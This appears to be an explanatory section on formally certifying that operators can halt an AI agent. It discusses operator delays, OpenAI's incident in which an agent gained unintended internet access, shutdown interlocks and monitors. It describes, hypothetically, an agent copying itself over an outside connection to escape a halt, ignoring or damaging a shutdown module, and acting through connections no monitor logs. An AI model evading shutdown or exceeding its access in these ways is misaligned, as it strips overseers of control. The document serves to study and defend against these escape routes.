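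People also become worse at overseeing a system as they come to rely on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that users who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely, accept wrong suggestions, and lose track of what the system is doing. It also reviews evidence that operators lose the skills to intervene when they rarely need to. It is a position paper, and some of the evidence comes from older forms of automation or from users' own reports, but it gives a reason to doubt that an operator who passes a drill in the first week will react as well after a year.

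The deadline k does not cover these delays. The total time to a halt is

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect,

and the model checker bounds only the last term unless the model includes the operators' delays. In OpenAI's timeline, an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the affected service and resumed the evaluations. On 19 July, after a security alert, it began to stop the active runs of the evaluation behind the incident, 54 days after the first unintended access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

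Differences in what people knew contributed to the delay. OpenAI reports that an internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but that its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident in July. A model that represents the whole company as a single player, op, who sees everything any employee sees, would leave this out. A better model has separate players for the people with the information and the people with the authority to stop a run, and represents the message between them as a step that can fail.

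Trials with people can supply some of the missing figures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether overseers detect a problem, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their mental load is, and how well the system recovers. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive, that their results may not transfer to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them.

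A certificate could also protect the operators. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Melanie Fink's concern that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented. The formal test is whether op had a uniform strategy for a timely halt at the moment in question, and if op had none, the design is at fault.

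### Does the model have to be faithful to the world?

The halting certificate is a small case of a broader programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems should come with safety guarantees made up of three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model. They favour proof because it covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations someone tried. For the stop signal, the implementation model is the world model and the halting formula is the specification.

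Critics object that no faithful model of the world is available. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents are built to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that verification is also limited in principle, particularly for systems that modify themselves, although checking a fixed structure is still decidable.

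The objection is weaker than it looks for halting claims, because the model can exaggerate the agent's power and let it choose any outcome that the engineer cannot predict. The model must correctly represent the effect of op's stop order and a limit on what the agent can affect.

A relay that cuts the power to a machine can be modelled with little more than the state of the relay and whether the machine has power. Everything else, including all the software, can be left to the agent. If no move of the agent can affect the relay, op can cut the power, and the proof doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argued early on for this kind of narrow interlock, a small verified module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override the AI's actions. It also argued that the AI should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module. That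 is a sensible second line of defence, but the formula requires that the agent be unable to damage or ignore the module.

The proof for a narrow interlock is simple because "halted" has a narrow meaning. The relay stops one machine, but not a copy of the agent on another. If "halted" has to include copies, the model must cover every route by which a copy could leave, and the objection about faithful models partly applies again. Requiring the halt to be safe can also add to what the model must cover. A power cut may be safe enough for a server, but a vehicle on a motorway needs a controlled stop, and whether it can make one depends on the traffic and the road.

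The critics are therefore right about "halted everywhere and safe" for an agent with open access to the internet, but much less persuasive about "this machine has no power". Between these extremes, engineers can make the claim easier to prove by restricting the agent. *The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* discusses a shield, which is a monitor whose rules are written in a logic simple enough that checking them always finishes. With a shield, the AI can no longer take decisions that this logic cannot express. The paper also discusses halting the system after each self-modification and verifying it again before it resumes, which makes the system less available. A halting certificate should likewise be rechecked whenever the agent gains a tool or credential, since either may give it a new move.

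Engineers can also monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs, with an alarm that goes off if something happens that the implementation model does not allow. This helps only if op can still force a halt when the alarm comes, which op can no longer do at c in the copying example.

Suppose instead that the agent has to open an outside connection before it can copy itself. This adds a state o between r0 and c. At o the connection is open, and op's stop order still leads to h even if the agent tries to copy itself at the same step. With a human at the console, ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false, because op may wait at o while the agent moves on to c. If the monitor stops the system at o, every move from o leads to h, and the formula with k = 2 is true at r0 again.

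The monitor therefore has to act before the agent's next step, and a human who first has to read an alarm will often be too slow. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from its incident and calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". An automatic stop will sometimes halt an agent that has done nothing wrong, so the engineer also has to show that an unnecessary halt is safe. The monitor can react only to events that its sensors record. If the agent can open a connection that appears in no log the monitor reads, the model has to include that as one of the agent's moves.
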